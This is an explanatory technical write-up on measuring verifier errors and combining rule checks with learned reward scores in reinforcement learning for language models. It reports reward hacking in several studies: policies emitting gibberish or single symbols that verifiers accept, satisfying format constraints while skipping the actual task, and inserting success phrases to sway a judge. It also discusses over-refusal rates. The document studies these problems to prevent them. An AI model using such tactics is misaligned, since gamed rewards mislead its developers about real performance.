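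The fine-tuned verifier failed because the policy stopped producing the kind of answer the verifier had been tested on. After about 450 training steps, the verifier's rewards rose while GPT-4o judged the same responses to be getting worse. The policy had started producing single symbols or gibberish, which could pass as correct. The labelled set could not expose this weakness because ordinary maths answers don't look like that. Huang and colleagues then built a test from 13 such patterns, which showed that fine-tuning had raised the verifier's error rate on misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%.

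The untuned model also failed many of these tests, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find its weaknesses, so this result gives little reason to trust the same verifier with a stronger policy. xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was more promising. It wrongly accepted at most 1.1% of the main patterns, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

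Most of these results come from a single run per verifier, scored at the run's best checkpoint, so the gap between 57.0 and 57.3 is not evidence of a real difference. The collapse of the fine-tuned verifier is more convincing because it occurred on all three datasets.

### When a second opinion helps

TinyV, a separate system, also consults a 1.5-billion-parameter model only after the rule check rejects a response. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per training step. The same project found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected. This share rises with the policy's accuracy. For the MATH-500 rule check above, about 6% of rejections would be correct if the policy got 40% of responses right, and about 29%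 if it got 80% right.

Whether using a model to recheck the answers a rule rejects raises J depends on the model's false positives. A rule check without false positives rejects every wrong answer, so the model rechecks all of them. If the MATH-500 model verifier did the rechecking, the hybrid would accept 33.6% of wrong answers. Even if the model recovered every false negative, the hybrid's J could not exceed 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the rule alone. A model with a false-positive rate above 10.4% can't improve on that rule check.

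Huang and colleagues' hybrid passes this test. In the dataset for their main runs, only about 7% of the rejected responses were correct, and the small model had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50 on them. The model therefore accepted roughly 2% of the wrong answers while recovering half of the false negatives. The comparison isn't possible for TinyV because its false-positive rate is unreported.

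A developer can also keep the rule's verdicts and correct the training update for their errors. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rule's rejections to TinyV, estimate the false-negative rate from the verdicts it reverses, and reweight the updates to compensate. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over six maths benchmarks was 41.1 with the rule check, 43.1 with the correction and 29.6 when a language-model judge supplied the reward directly. The low score with the judge is consistent with the model verifier's low J on MATH-500, but it could also be because the trained model exploited the judge.

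### Accuracy of learned reward models

A learned reward model's scores have no natural pass mark, so developers test the model on comparisons. They hold back some preference pairs from its training and count how often the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because labellers disagree with one another, a result well below 100% may be as good as the labels allow.

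RewardBench 2, the public benchmark that RLAR's agent used to choose among reward models, has a harder format for most of its prompts. The reward model scores four responses, only one of which is good, and succeeds if it scores that one highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The benchmark covers subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety, so the average score can hide a weakness in the area a project needs.

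Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, but training also uses the distances between them. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 3, 0.1 and 0. The order is the same, so both models would have the same accuracy. In GRPO, however, the middle response gets an advantage of about +0.27 from the first model and −0.67 from the second, so training would reinforce that response with the first model and suppress it with the second.

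In an early experiment on small models, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones (*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*). They trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, saved them at many stages of training, and used them to train T5 language models with PPO. The result held for all three qualities. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led the policies to overfit.

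The evidence for a paradox is thin, though. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, and their own accuracy was only 70% to 78%, about the same as that of the most accurate reward models in the comparison. Picking the best of many runs also favours runs that scored well by chance.

The weaker claim, that accuracy on its own is a poor guide, has more support. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on the original RewardBench but trained better policies. They also cite xVerify, which was far more accurate than a standard maths rule check but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward. Accuracy is still useful for ruling signals out. In another study they cover, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

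The learned score should be tested on the kind of pairs it will have to rank. If a rule check already decides whether an answer is correct, the learned score only has to rank correct answers against each other, so its accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer mostly doesn't matter.

### A short test procedure

The responses should come from the policy that is about to enter training, with the same prompts, sampling settings and answer format as the planned run. About 400 correct and 400 incorrect responses are enough for a first decision. At that size, a false-negative rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the J of the MATH-500 model verifier would have a margin of about 0.06. If the signal accepts none of the 400 incorrect responses, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

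Within each set of 400, every response should answer a different prompt, because errors cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule check's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. With that correlation, 800 responses to 100 prompts provide about as much information as 170 independent responses.

Experts should label at least part of the set without seeing the signal's output. A strong language model can label the rest if its labels closely match theirs, as GPT-4o's did for Huang and colleagues. It should not be the model under test or a closely related one, because the two may make the same mistakes. Labellers should judge whether the response is correct, not only whether it matches the reference, because references contain errors. For a learned reward model, labellers instead compare pairs of the policy's own responses.

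The developer then divides the responses into slices by answer format, subject, language and level of difficulty, and computes J separately for each. Difficulty deserves particular attention because one verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. With 100 correct responses in a slice, a false-negative rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to find serious failures. If J is near 0 in a slice, its prompts need a different signal or should stay out of training. For any model-based signal, the set should also include empty answers, single symbols and stock opening phrases.

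The test needs repeating whenever the verifier, its prompt or the answer extraction changes, and on fresh responses as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% when stronger models produced the answers, although this compared different models, not stages of one training run. For a long run, it is safer to check a small random sample every few hundred steps. The sample should include accepted responses, because rechecking only rejections, as Cai and colleagues do, can't detect a rise in false positives.

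## Formulas for combining a rule check with a learned score

Once a developer knows how often the rule check and the learned score are wrong, the two must be combined into one reward. Training with one reasonable-looking formula can make the policy produce a given answer more often, while training with another can make it produce the same answer less often.

Five answers to one prompt show how the formulas differ. Each answer has a rule result r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a raw learned score s. Written as (r, s), the answers are A (1, 0.2), B (1, 0.9), C (0, 1.6), D (0, −0.5) and E (1, −0.3). Suppose for now that the rule is always right, so A, B and E are correct, and C and D are wrong even though C has the highest learned score.

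The table gives the reward for each answer under seven formulas. Here σ(s) is the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | E | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, r + s | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.60 | −0.50 | 0.70 | B, C, A, E, D |
| Product, r · s | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | B, A, C = D, E |
| Product with squashed score, r · σ(s) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | B, A, E, C = D |
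| Threshold penalty, threshold at 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A = B, E, C = D |
| Sum with squashed score, r + σ(s) | 1.55 | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.43 | B, A, E, C, D |
| Score bands, half-width 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | B, A, E, C, D |
| Constraint, multiplier at 2.2 | 2.40 | 3.10 | 1.60 | −0.50 | 1.90 | B, A, E, C, D |

### Weighted sums

The simplest formula is w · r + s, where r is the result of the rule check, s is the learned score and w is the weight on the rule. It assumes that one point of learned score is worth the same amount of correctness on every prompt. With w = 1, the wrong answer C gets a higher reward than the correct answer A. GRPO would also push the policy towards C and away from the correct answer E, because C's reward is above the average of 0.98 and E's is below it.

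Any weight above 1.9, the gap between C's learned score and E's, would fix this example. But the learned score has no upper limit, so no fixed weight is safe for every prompt, and the gap can grow during training. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a policy only on the scores of a maths reward model, using problems whose answers are hard to verify. The average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to almost zero. A weight that looked large enough at the start would have been far too small by then.

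They also tried weighted sums, giving the rule 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 maths problems with each reward. On four benchmarks with easily checked answers, the models trained with the sums averaged 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9, compared with 58.3 for the rule alone. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for programs to match, they scored 60.2, 61.4 and 60.4, compared with 61.0 for the rule alone. Equal weighting did best, but it beat the rule alone by only 0.4 points in each case. The paper doesn't state whether the learned scores were rescaled first, so the rule may not have had the larger effect on the reward even at 90% of the weight.

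Some developers give the rule a small weight. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models that predict how a terminal, website or app will respond to an agent's action. A language-model judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as format and factuality, and the ratings are added to give a score from 5 to 25. For part of the data, a rule-based program also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The team weighted the judge's score and the program's score 9:1.

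If the mix is read as a weighted average, a failed check lowers the score by 2.5 points. Raising three of the five ratings by one point each adds 2.7 points, more than offsetting the failure. This matters because the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. The team presents the rule as an anchor against this exploit. It also told the judge to require exact matches for deterministic content and removed everything except the prediction before judging. Because the rule has so little weight, the other two measures probably did more to counter the exploit.

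The mix trained stably. By contrast, training converged slowly when the judge chose between the prediction and the starting model's output, and barely converged when it assessed whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Developers can also fit the weights to labelled data, as OpenAI did for its safety rules.

### Gates and products

In a gate, the rule check determines whether the learned score counts at all. Multiplying the two, r · s, works only if every learned score is positive. E's score is negative, so E ends up below both wrong answers, and GRPO would suppress it more strongly than any other answer in the group. The policy would get a higher reward for failing the check than for passing it with an answer whose learned score is negative. The zero point of a learned score is arbitrary, so shifting all the scores upwards could reverse this outcome without any change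 in the answers.

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with a length penalty, which they used to reduce the learned score of long answers by a percentage while training a model for the company T-Tech. Taking 30% off a score of −2 gives −1.4, which rewards the long answer. They therefore gave the percentage the same sign as the score, so that a score of −2 has −30% taken off and becomes −2.6.

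Squashing the learned score before multiplying also solves the sign problem. With r · σ(s), all three correct answers score higher than the wrong ones, and the learned score determines the order of the correct answers. The wrong answers C and D both get 0, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. As with the rule alone, a prompt on which every answer fails gives no learning signal.

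A gate can also join two rule checks. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 107-million-parameter model on synthetic logic problems with such a reward. A wrong final answer scores 0 regardless of the derivation, a right answer with a flawed derivation scores 0.2, and a right answer with a matching derivation scores 1.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described a gate used in safety training that switched between two learned scores, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt belonged to a safety set or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Both scores ran from 0 to 1 before a final rescaling. The reward can jump at the 0.15 threshold, so a less safe answer can get a higher reward. For a prompt outside the safety set, an answer with a safety score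 of 0.14 gets 0.14, whereas an answer with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

OpenAI's later safe-completion training has no such jump. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose one answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores would favour the first answer, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them favours the second, 0.25 to 0.10. A useless refusal also scores poorly, so training pushes the policy towards help it can safely offer. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and reported that, compared with refusal-based training, it improved safety on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, made failures less severe and made answers more helpful. The method depends on both graders being accurate,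 since a safety score wrongly set near 0 removes nearly all the reward for a good answer.

### Threshold penalties

A response can pass instruction-following checks without answering the question. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on such checks alone. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, their new benchmark of unfamiliar constraints. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

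One prompt was a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required certain keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted sections. The trained policy repeatedly printed the required keywords in bold and did none of the maths.

To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned score S to the rule reward V through a threshold:

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

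F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was roughly the average score their reward model gave over a large set of responses. The example answers have much lower scores, so the table uses a threshold of 0. Answer E passes the rule but scores below the threshold, so it gets 0.5, which is less than A and B get but more than the wrong answers get.

The learned score matters only in whether it is above or below the threshold, so the policy gains nothing by pushing it far above. This limits over-optimisation, but it also removes any difference between A and B. The size of the step in reward at the threshold must be chosen carefully when a prompt has several constraints. Suppose V is the fraction of constraints met. A good answer that meets two of five constraints earns 1.4, while a poor answer that meets all five earns 0.5. A poor answer that meets one of the five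 earns −0.3, which is worse than meeting none.

After 1,100 steps with the combined reward, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Its gain on IFBench was about 4.5 points, compared with 19 with the rule alone, though the paper describes instruction following as slightly lower. The formula may not be the only cause of the smaller gain, since this run also sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of 16.

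Learned scores aren't comparable across prompts, so Tsymboi and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the fixed threshold with a separate one for each prompt. Each threshold is the average learned score of eight answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-235B. Any constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt then shifts the threshold and the policy's score equally.

Their earlier run with rule checks alone had failed in much the same way as in the flower-shop example. One prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them, and required the answer to be an acrostic of the word "EXAMPLE". The policy printed only the seven letters, each on its own line.

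They compared several fixes on an 8-billion-parameter model by measuring the share of individual instructions it followed in a Russian version of IFEval. The share was 0.765 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 0.802 with thresholds from the stronger model, 0.793 with thresholds from the policy's starting version and 0.791 with thresholds from reference answers. With a simple length penalty it was 0.794, and with a penalty from a language-model judge it was 0.764.

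These differences are small, and the benchmark measures only whether constraints hold, not the answer quality that the threshold is meant to protect. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model are more informative, and they show that the policy learned the constraints without a collapse in answer quality. The version trained for instruction following improved from 0.787 to 0.827 on the Russian IFEval and from 92.45 to 94.88 on a Russian version of Arena-Hard, but fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on the company's own test of general quality.

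A threshold set using a stronger model can still be badly placed. If the policy is much weaker, nearly all of its answers fall below the threshold and get the same penalty, so the learned score no longer separates them. If the policy becomes better than the stronger model, nearly all of its answers land above the threshold, and the learned score again fails to separate them.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy, rather than a reward model, to measure how probable a response is given the request without its constraints. For example, a list of keywords is an improbable reply to a question about flower prices.

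Rewarding likelihood directly led the policy to repeat itself, because repetition is highly predictable. The researchers therefore add a bonus of 0.1 only when the likelihood falls within a band and the response meets at least one constraint. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with its constraints and once without them, and the likelihoods of these two answers normally set the lower and upper edges of the band. A response below the band keeps its rule reward but gets no bonus, while a response above it gets zero reward, even if it meets every constraint.

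The rule reward is the fraction of constraints met. Training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, and the 0.1 bonus can't make up for missing one. Each edge depends on a single sampled answer, so one odd sample can distort the reward for that prompt throughout training.

The experiments covered five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With rule checks alone, the average share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality on a scale from 1 to 10. With the likelihood band, that share rose to 34.64% and quality was 4.59.

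The band therefore kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction that rule checks alone produced, but much of that gain came from poor answers. On prompts where the starting model had failed the check and the trained one passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with rule checks alone and by 0.28 with the band. Much larger models can also satisfy a constraint with a poor answer. When asked for a response with exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. That response scored 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the constraint.

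### Squashing the learned score

Adding a squashed score, r + σ(s), ranks every correct answer in the example above every wrong one, because passing the rule adds 1 and the sigmoid always adds less than 1. Unlike a gate, this sum also ranks the wrong answers against each other, with C above D.

The drawback is that the sigmoid flattens out at high scores. Learned scores of 4 and 6, for example, become 0.982 and 0.998. If a reward model's scores are usually above 10, almost every answer would get nearly the same squashed score. The developer can avoid this by first subtracting a reference score for the prompt, so that typical answers fall on the steep part of the curve.

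*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) converts each score s into log σ(s − s_ref), where s_ref is a reference score, and adds the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(s − s_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the answer to one with score s_ref. If the two judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on both. OpenAI's safe-completion reward is similar because it multiplies two scores, and multiplying positive scores ranks answers in the same order as adding their logarithms.

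With the logarithm, a learned score can still override the rule check, because a high score can add only a limited amount but a low score can subtract any amount. With a reference score of 0, for example, a correct answer with a learned score of −3 would get 1 − 3.05 = −2.05, which is lower than the wrong answer C's −0.18. The plain sigmoid limits both the increase and the decrease.

### Separate score bands

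Tao and colleagues set the limits explicitly in their method, HERO. For each prompt, they split the responses into those that pass the rule and those that fail, and find the lowest and highest learned score in each group. They then rescale:

failing: −α + 2α · (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

passing: 1 − β + 2β · (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With α and β both set to 0.05, answers that fail the rule check get a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers that pass get one between 0.95 and 1.05. The paper used 0.05 when training on easily checked problems and 0.1 on harder or mixed ones. In the example, answer C has the highest learned score of the five, but its reward can't exceed 0.05 because it fails the rule check.

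The rescaling depends only on the answers to the same prompt, so the reward model's arbitrary zero and scale don't affect the result. But it also exaggerates trivial differences. If only two answers pass, with learned scores of 0.90 and 0.91, they get 0.95 and 1.05. If only one passes, there is no other passing answer to compare it with, and it gets 0.95, the bottom of its band.

HERO did better than either the rule check or the learned score alone. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after a short round of imitation training. The easy column averages four benchmarks whose answers a program can match. The hard column averages HardVerify-Math and a set of about 750 textbook questions, with GPT-4o comparing the answers.

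| Training problems | Reward | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Rule check | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | Learned reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Rule check | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | Learned reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

After training on hard-to-verify problems, HERO beat the reward model by less than 3 points in either column. Its large lead on hard tests came from training on easy problems, where the rule is most reliable. But a second, weaker model trained with HERO on easy problems scored only 32.6 on the hard tests, compared with 30.3 with the rule check, and did worse than the rule check on HardVerify-Math. When this model was trained on hard-to-verify problems, HERO beat the reward model by 5.6 points on the easy tests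 and 3.7 on the hard ones.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the learned scores vary widely. The full method scored 62.0 on the easy benchmarks and 73.2 on HardVerify-Math. It scored 60.8 and 69.4 without the prompt weighting, and the best weighted sum scored 58.7 and 61.4, so the bands account for most of the improvement over the weighted sum. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference.

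Anyone reproducing the weighting would have to settle two details. First, the published formula multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, and GRPO would cancel that number when it divides by the standard deviation. The paper calls the step advantage reweighting, so the weight may have been applied after that division. Second, the main text and the appendix give different settings.

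Another experiment spread out the rewards of failing answers but gave all passing answers the same reward. Scores rose from 59.4 to 61.4 on easy benchmarks and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard ones, so the spread among failures seems to matter more than the spread among passes. One reason is that prompts on which every answer fails now produce a learning signal. Another is that some of the failures are correct answers that the rule rejected.

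### When the rule is wrong

So far, C has been a wrong answer. Suppose instead that C is correct but uses a notation the rule doesn't recognise. Every formula that keeps passing answers ahead now works against it. GRPO would give C these advantages:

| Formula | Advantage of C |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | −1.22 |
| Product with squashed score | −1.16 |
| Score bands, half-width 0.05 | −1.12 |
| Sum with squashed score | −0.70 |
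| Raw sum | +0.74 |

Of these formulas, only the raw sum encourages C, and it does so whether or not C is correct. With score bands, C gets a higher reward than other rejected answers, but the policy still learns to avoid it whenever enough other answers pass. If all the answers to a prompt fail, the learned score alone determines how their rewards differ. GRPO's normalisation then turns even a narrow band into full-sized advantages, which helps if C is correct but otherwise trains the policy to produce wrong answers that the reward model scores highly.

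How often this matters depends on the problems. Tao and colleagues tested a standard maths checker on 750 responses to the HardVerify-Math problems. It accepted no wrong answers but rejected 31.6% of the correct ones, so about one in four of the answers it rejected was correct. The 7-billion-parameter reward model, with a pass mark of 1, recognised 91.7% of the correct answers but accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. Letting it decide instead would prevent some false rejections but add a larger number of false acceptances. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid that sends only the rule's rejections to a separate verifier, which corrects some of the rule's mistakes before the formula applies.

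False positives cause the opposite problem. Suppose program E has a bug that a weak test suite misses, and the reward model gives E a low score because of the bug. A formula that ranks every passing answer above every failing one will still rank E above all failing programs. Strict ordering therefore suits answer matching, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, better than a thin set of unit tests.

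The labelled responses from the error measurement can help the developer choose a formula. The developer compares the share of correct answers among rejected responses with high learned scores to the share among accepted responses with low ones. If the rejected group is correct more often, the strict ordering is wrong for that kind of prompt, and the rule needs repair before any formula can work well.

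### Constraints with a multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can state a target and let training find the weight. The problem becomes to maximise the average learned score while keeping the share of responses that pass the rule at or above a level c. The usual method trains on s + λ · r and adjusts the multiplier λ after each step:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (c − pass rate))

η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. λ grows when too few responses pass the rule check, which gives the rule more weight, and shrinks when more pass than necessary.

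In the example, three of five answers pass, so the pass rate is 0.6. Suppose c is 0.9 and both λ and η start at 1. The first reward is then the raw sum, which ranks C second. If the pass rate stays the same, λ rises by 0.3 per step and reaches 2.2 after four steps, which ranks all the correct answers above the incorrect ones.

With a target of 0.5, the same group already passes often enough, so the multiplier falls towards 0 and the ranking comes to depend on the learned score, which puts C first. The constraint applies to the average, so it allows individual failures as long as they are rare enough. That suits a requirement such as keeping most responses in one language, but not a rule that every answer has to follow.

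Errors in the rule check also limit which pass-rate targets are achievable. The MATH-500 rule check from the previous section rejects 10.4% of correct answers, so even a policy that answered every problem correctly would pass only 89.6% of the time. With a target of 95%, the multiplier would keep growing until the learned score had almost no effect.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to learned scores, using a small dialogue model and a reward made of several components. For each component, they looked for the level beyond which a higher score no longer meant a better response, and used multipliers to keep the score near that level. These constraints guard against scores that are too high rather than too low. Finding the level requires a trusted measure of quality for at least some responses.

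Meta's researchers later moved from an average constraint to a check on each response. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) used a "mixture of judges", in which programs checked requirements such as correct maths and language models checked requirements such as factual accuracy. In one version of the method, a response that fails any judge gets zero, and a response that passes gets its score relative to a baseline answer, squashed into a bounded range. This is another gate, and it needs no multiplier. Each type of task also had its own reward model and judges, so a single formula didn't have to balance maths against chat.

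Tsymboi and colleagues trained separate copies of their model for general quality, instruction following and calling software tools, each with its own reward, and then merged the copies' parameters. The merged model scored 0.799 on the Russian IFEval and 65.96 on a Russian tool-calling benchmark, while a single model trained on all three rewards from the same starting point scored 0.770 and 60.88. Joint training came close to the merged model only when it started from the copy already trained for general quality and used 1.7 times the training budget. Merging removes the need to weigh tool calls against chat, but the instruction-following copy still needed its threshold formula because its rule and learned score apply to the same response.

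## Fitting the weights of many written rules: OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

The formulas so far combine one rule result with one learned score. A safety policy can contain twenty or more written rules, and adding them all to a learned score requires a weight for each. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes how an OpenAI team fitted such weights to data.

The team turned to written rules because preference labels had given it too little control. In one experiment, annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

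### From a policy to yes-or-no statements

The team began with a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigns each request one of three response types. In a hard refusal, for instance to a request for malware, the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help. In a soft refusal, for users who mention harming themselves, the model acknowledges how the user feels but gives no methods of self-harm. The third type, comply, covers ordinary requests and safe requests near the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text.

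The team then split the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology". The same proposition can count for or against a response. For example, a soft refusal has to encourage the user to seek professional help, but in a hard refusal that encouragement is a flaw.

A grader model answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a numerical feature of the response. The team had noticed that language models answer one narrow question more accurately than they apply a long policy. They chose a grader that OpenAI had fine-tuned only to be helpful, because it recognised disallowed content more precisely.

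Five more features give the probability that the response as a whole is ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed. Each probability is the product of the relevant proposition probabilities, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. Suppose an ideal refusal only had to apologise and avoid judgemental language. A response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on those two points would get 0.72 for "ideal" before rescaling. In total, the team used 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

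The method needs few human safety labels. Researchers marked the propositions as true or false for 518 responses and used these labels to refine the grader's prompts by hand.

### Fitting the weights

The reward for a response y to a prompt x is the learned score s plus the weighted features φ:

R(x, y) = s(x, y) + w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_N · φ_N(x, y)

The learned score comes from a reward model that OpenAI trained on helpfulness comparisons that included no unsafe requests. To find the weights, the team needed responses in a known order of quality, so it had a language model write four for each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these could be a perfect refusal, two refusals with random flaws such as moralising, and an answer with the disallowed content. Automatic filters, including the graders, checked that each response had the intended traits.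 The order of the four responses follows from the policy, so no person has to rank them.

The fit minimises a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which response a should rank above response b:

loss = max(0, 1 + R(x, b) − R(x, a))

The loss is zero once a leads by at least 1 point. Take two refusals and only two features, with made-up numbers:

| Response | Learned score | Apology | Judgemental | Total with weights 0.5 and −0.5 | Total with weights 1 and −1.5 |
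|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: short, polite refusal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| b: refusal with a lecture | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The reward model alone scores the lecture higher than the polite refusal. With the first pair of weights, the polite refusal leads by 0.05, and the loss is 1 + 0.75 − 0.80 = 0.95. Fitting therefore raises the weight on the apology and lowers the weight on judgemental language. With the second pair of weights, the lead is 1.10 and the loss is 0, so this comparison no longer changes the weights.

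The fit thus gives the rules about as much weight as they need to rank responses in the right order. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives this as the fit's purpose, because the reward model can then still guide qualities such as writing style. The weights also adapt to the scale of the reward model, because its score is part of the loss. A developer who changes the reward model should therefore fit the weights again, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate.

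The combined reward is still a weighted sum, so a high enough learned score can outweigh the rules. The fitted weights rank the synthetic responses correctly, but the policy may later produce responses that the reward ranks incorrectly.

Before any reinforcement learning, the team tested the reward on held-out prompts. The helpfulness reward model alone did not separate perfect refusals from flawed refusals or from disallowed answers. With the rules added, a worse response scored higher than the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for safe requests. These rates are probably too low, because the graders that supply the features also helped select the test responses.

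OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) contains the human-labelled responses, the fitting program and some example data. Other developers can therefore apply the method to their own reward models, but they can't repeat OpenAI's training runs, because the release doesn't include the models.

### Results against human safety labels

The team trained models of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4, and compared three ways of training them with PPO. Helpful-PPO used only the helpfulness data. Human-PPO added safety data from human annotators with several months' experience of similar work, who collected four responses to each safety prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. For RBR-PPO, the team first trained the models to imitate the ideal synthetic responses, then ran PPO with the helpfulness reward model plus the fitted rules.

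Researchers then rated responses from the largest models, with these results:

| Model | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-PPO | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human-PPO | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| RBR-PPO | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either of them is low. RBR-PPO's lead over Human-PPO is far larger than the standard errors. Its lead over Helpful-PPO is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance. The models' general abilities hardly differed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all three scored between 74.4% and 75.9%.

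The F1 scores depend heavily on how the team counted unsafe responses. The models should have refused 70 of the 353 prompts and answered the other 283, but the reported standard errors imply that the first column covers all 353. If every disallowed response came from those 70 prompts, RBR-PPO failed on about one in seven of them, Helpful-PPO on about one in three and Human-PPO on none. An F1 based on those rates would be about 91 for RBR-PPO and 92 for Human-PPO, so the rules would no longer have an advantage over human data.

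Human-PPO was also safer on every other measure of unsafe content. The team collected responses to 790 prompts that its moderation model had flagged as unsafe, taken from WildChat, a public set of real conversations. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, classified 14.3% of responses from Helpful-PPO as unsafe, compared with 4.8% from RBR-PPO and 1.2% from Human-PPO. The moderation model flagged 26.3%, 4.1% and 1.0%, respectively. Training with the rules therefore removed most of the unsafe content, but RBR-PPO still produced about four times as much as the model trained on human labels.

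The evidence on over-refusal is less independent, because the raters were researchers on the team who knew the policy well. They saw the responses in random order and without the models' names, but they may have recognised the models by their stock phrases. In both published examples of a hard refusal, RBR-PPO begins with "My apologies" and Human-PPO with "Sorry".

The raters also decided which requests were safe. Human-PPO refused only 4.5% of 198 safe prompts from XSTest, a public test with questions such as how to kill a Python process. The human evaluation also included those prompts, so most of the unnecessary refusals the raters counted must have come from the roughly 85 flagged WildChat prompts they considered safe. A stricter rater might have called some of those refusals correct.

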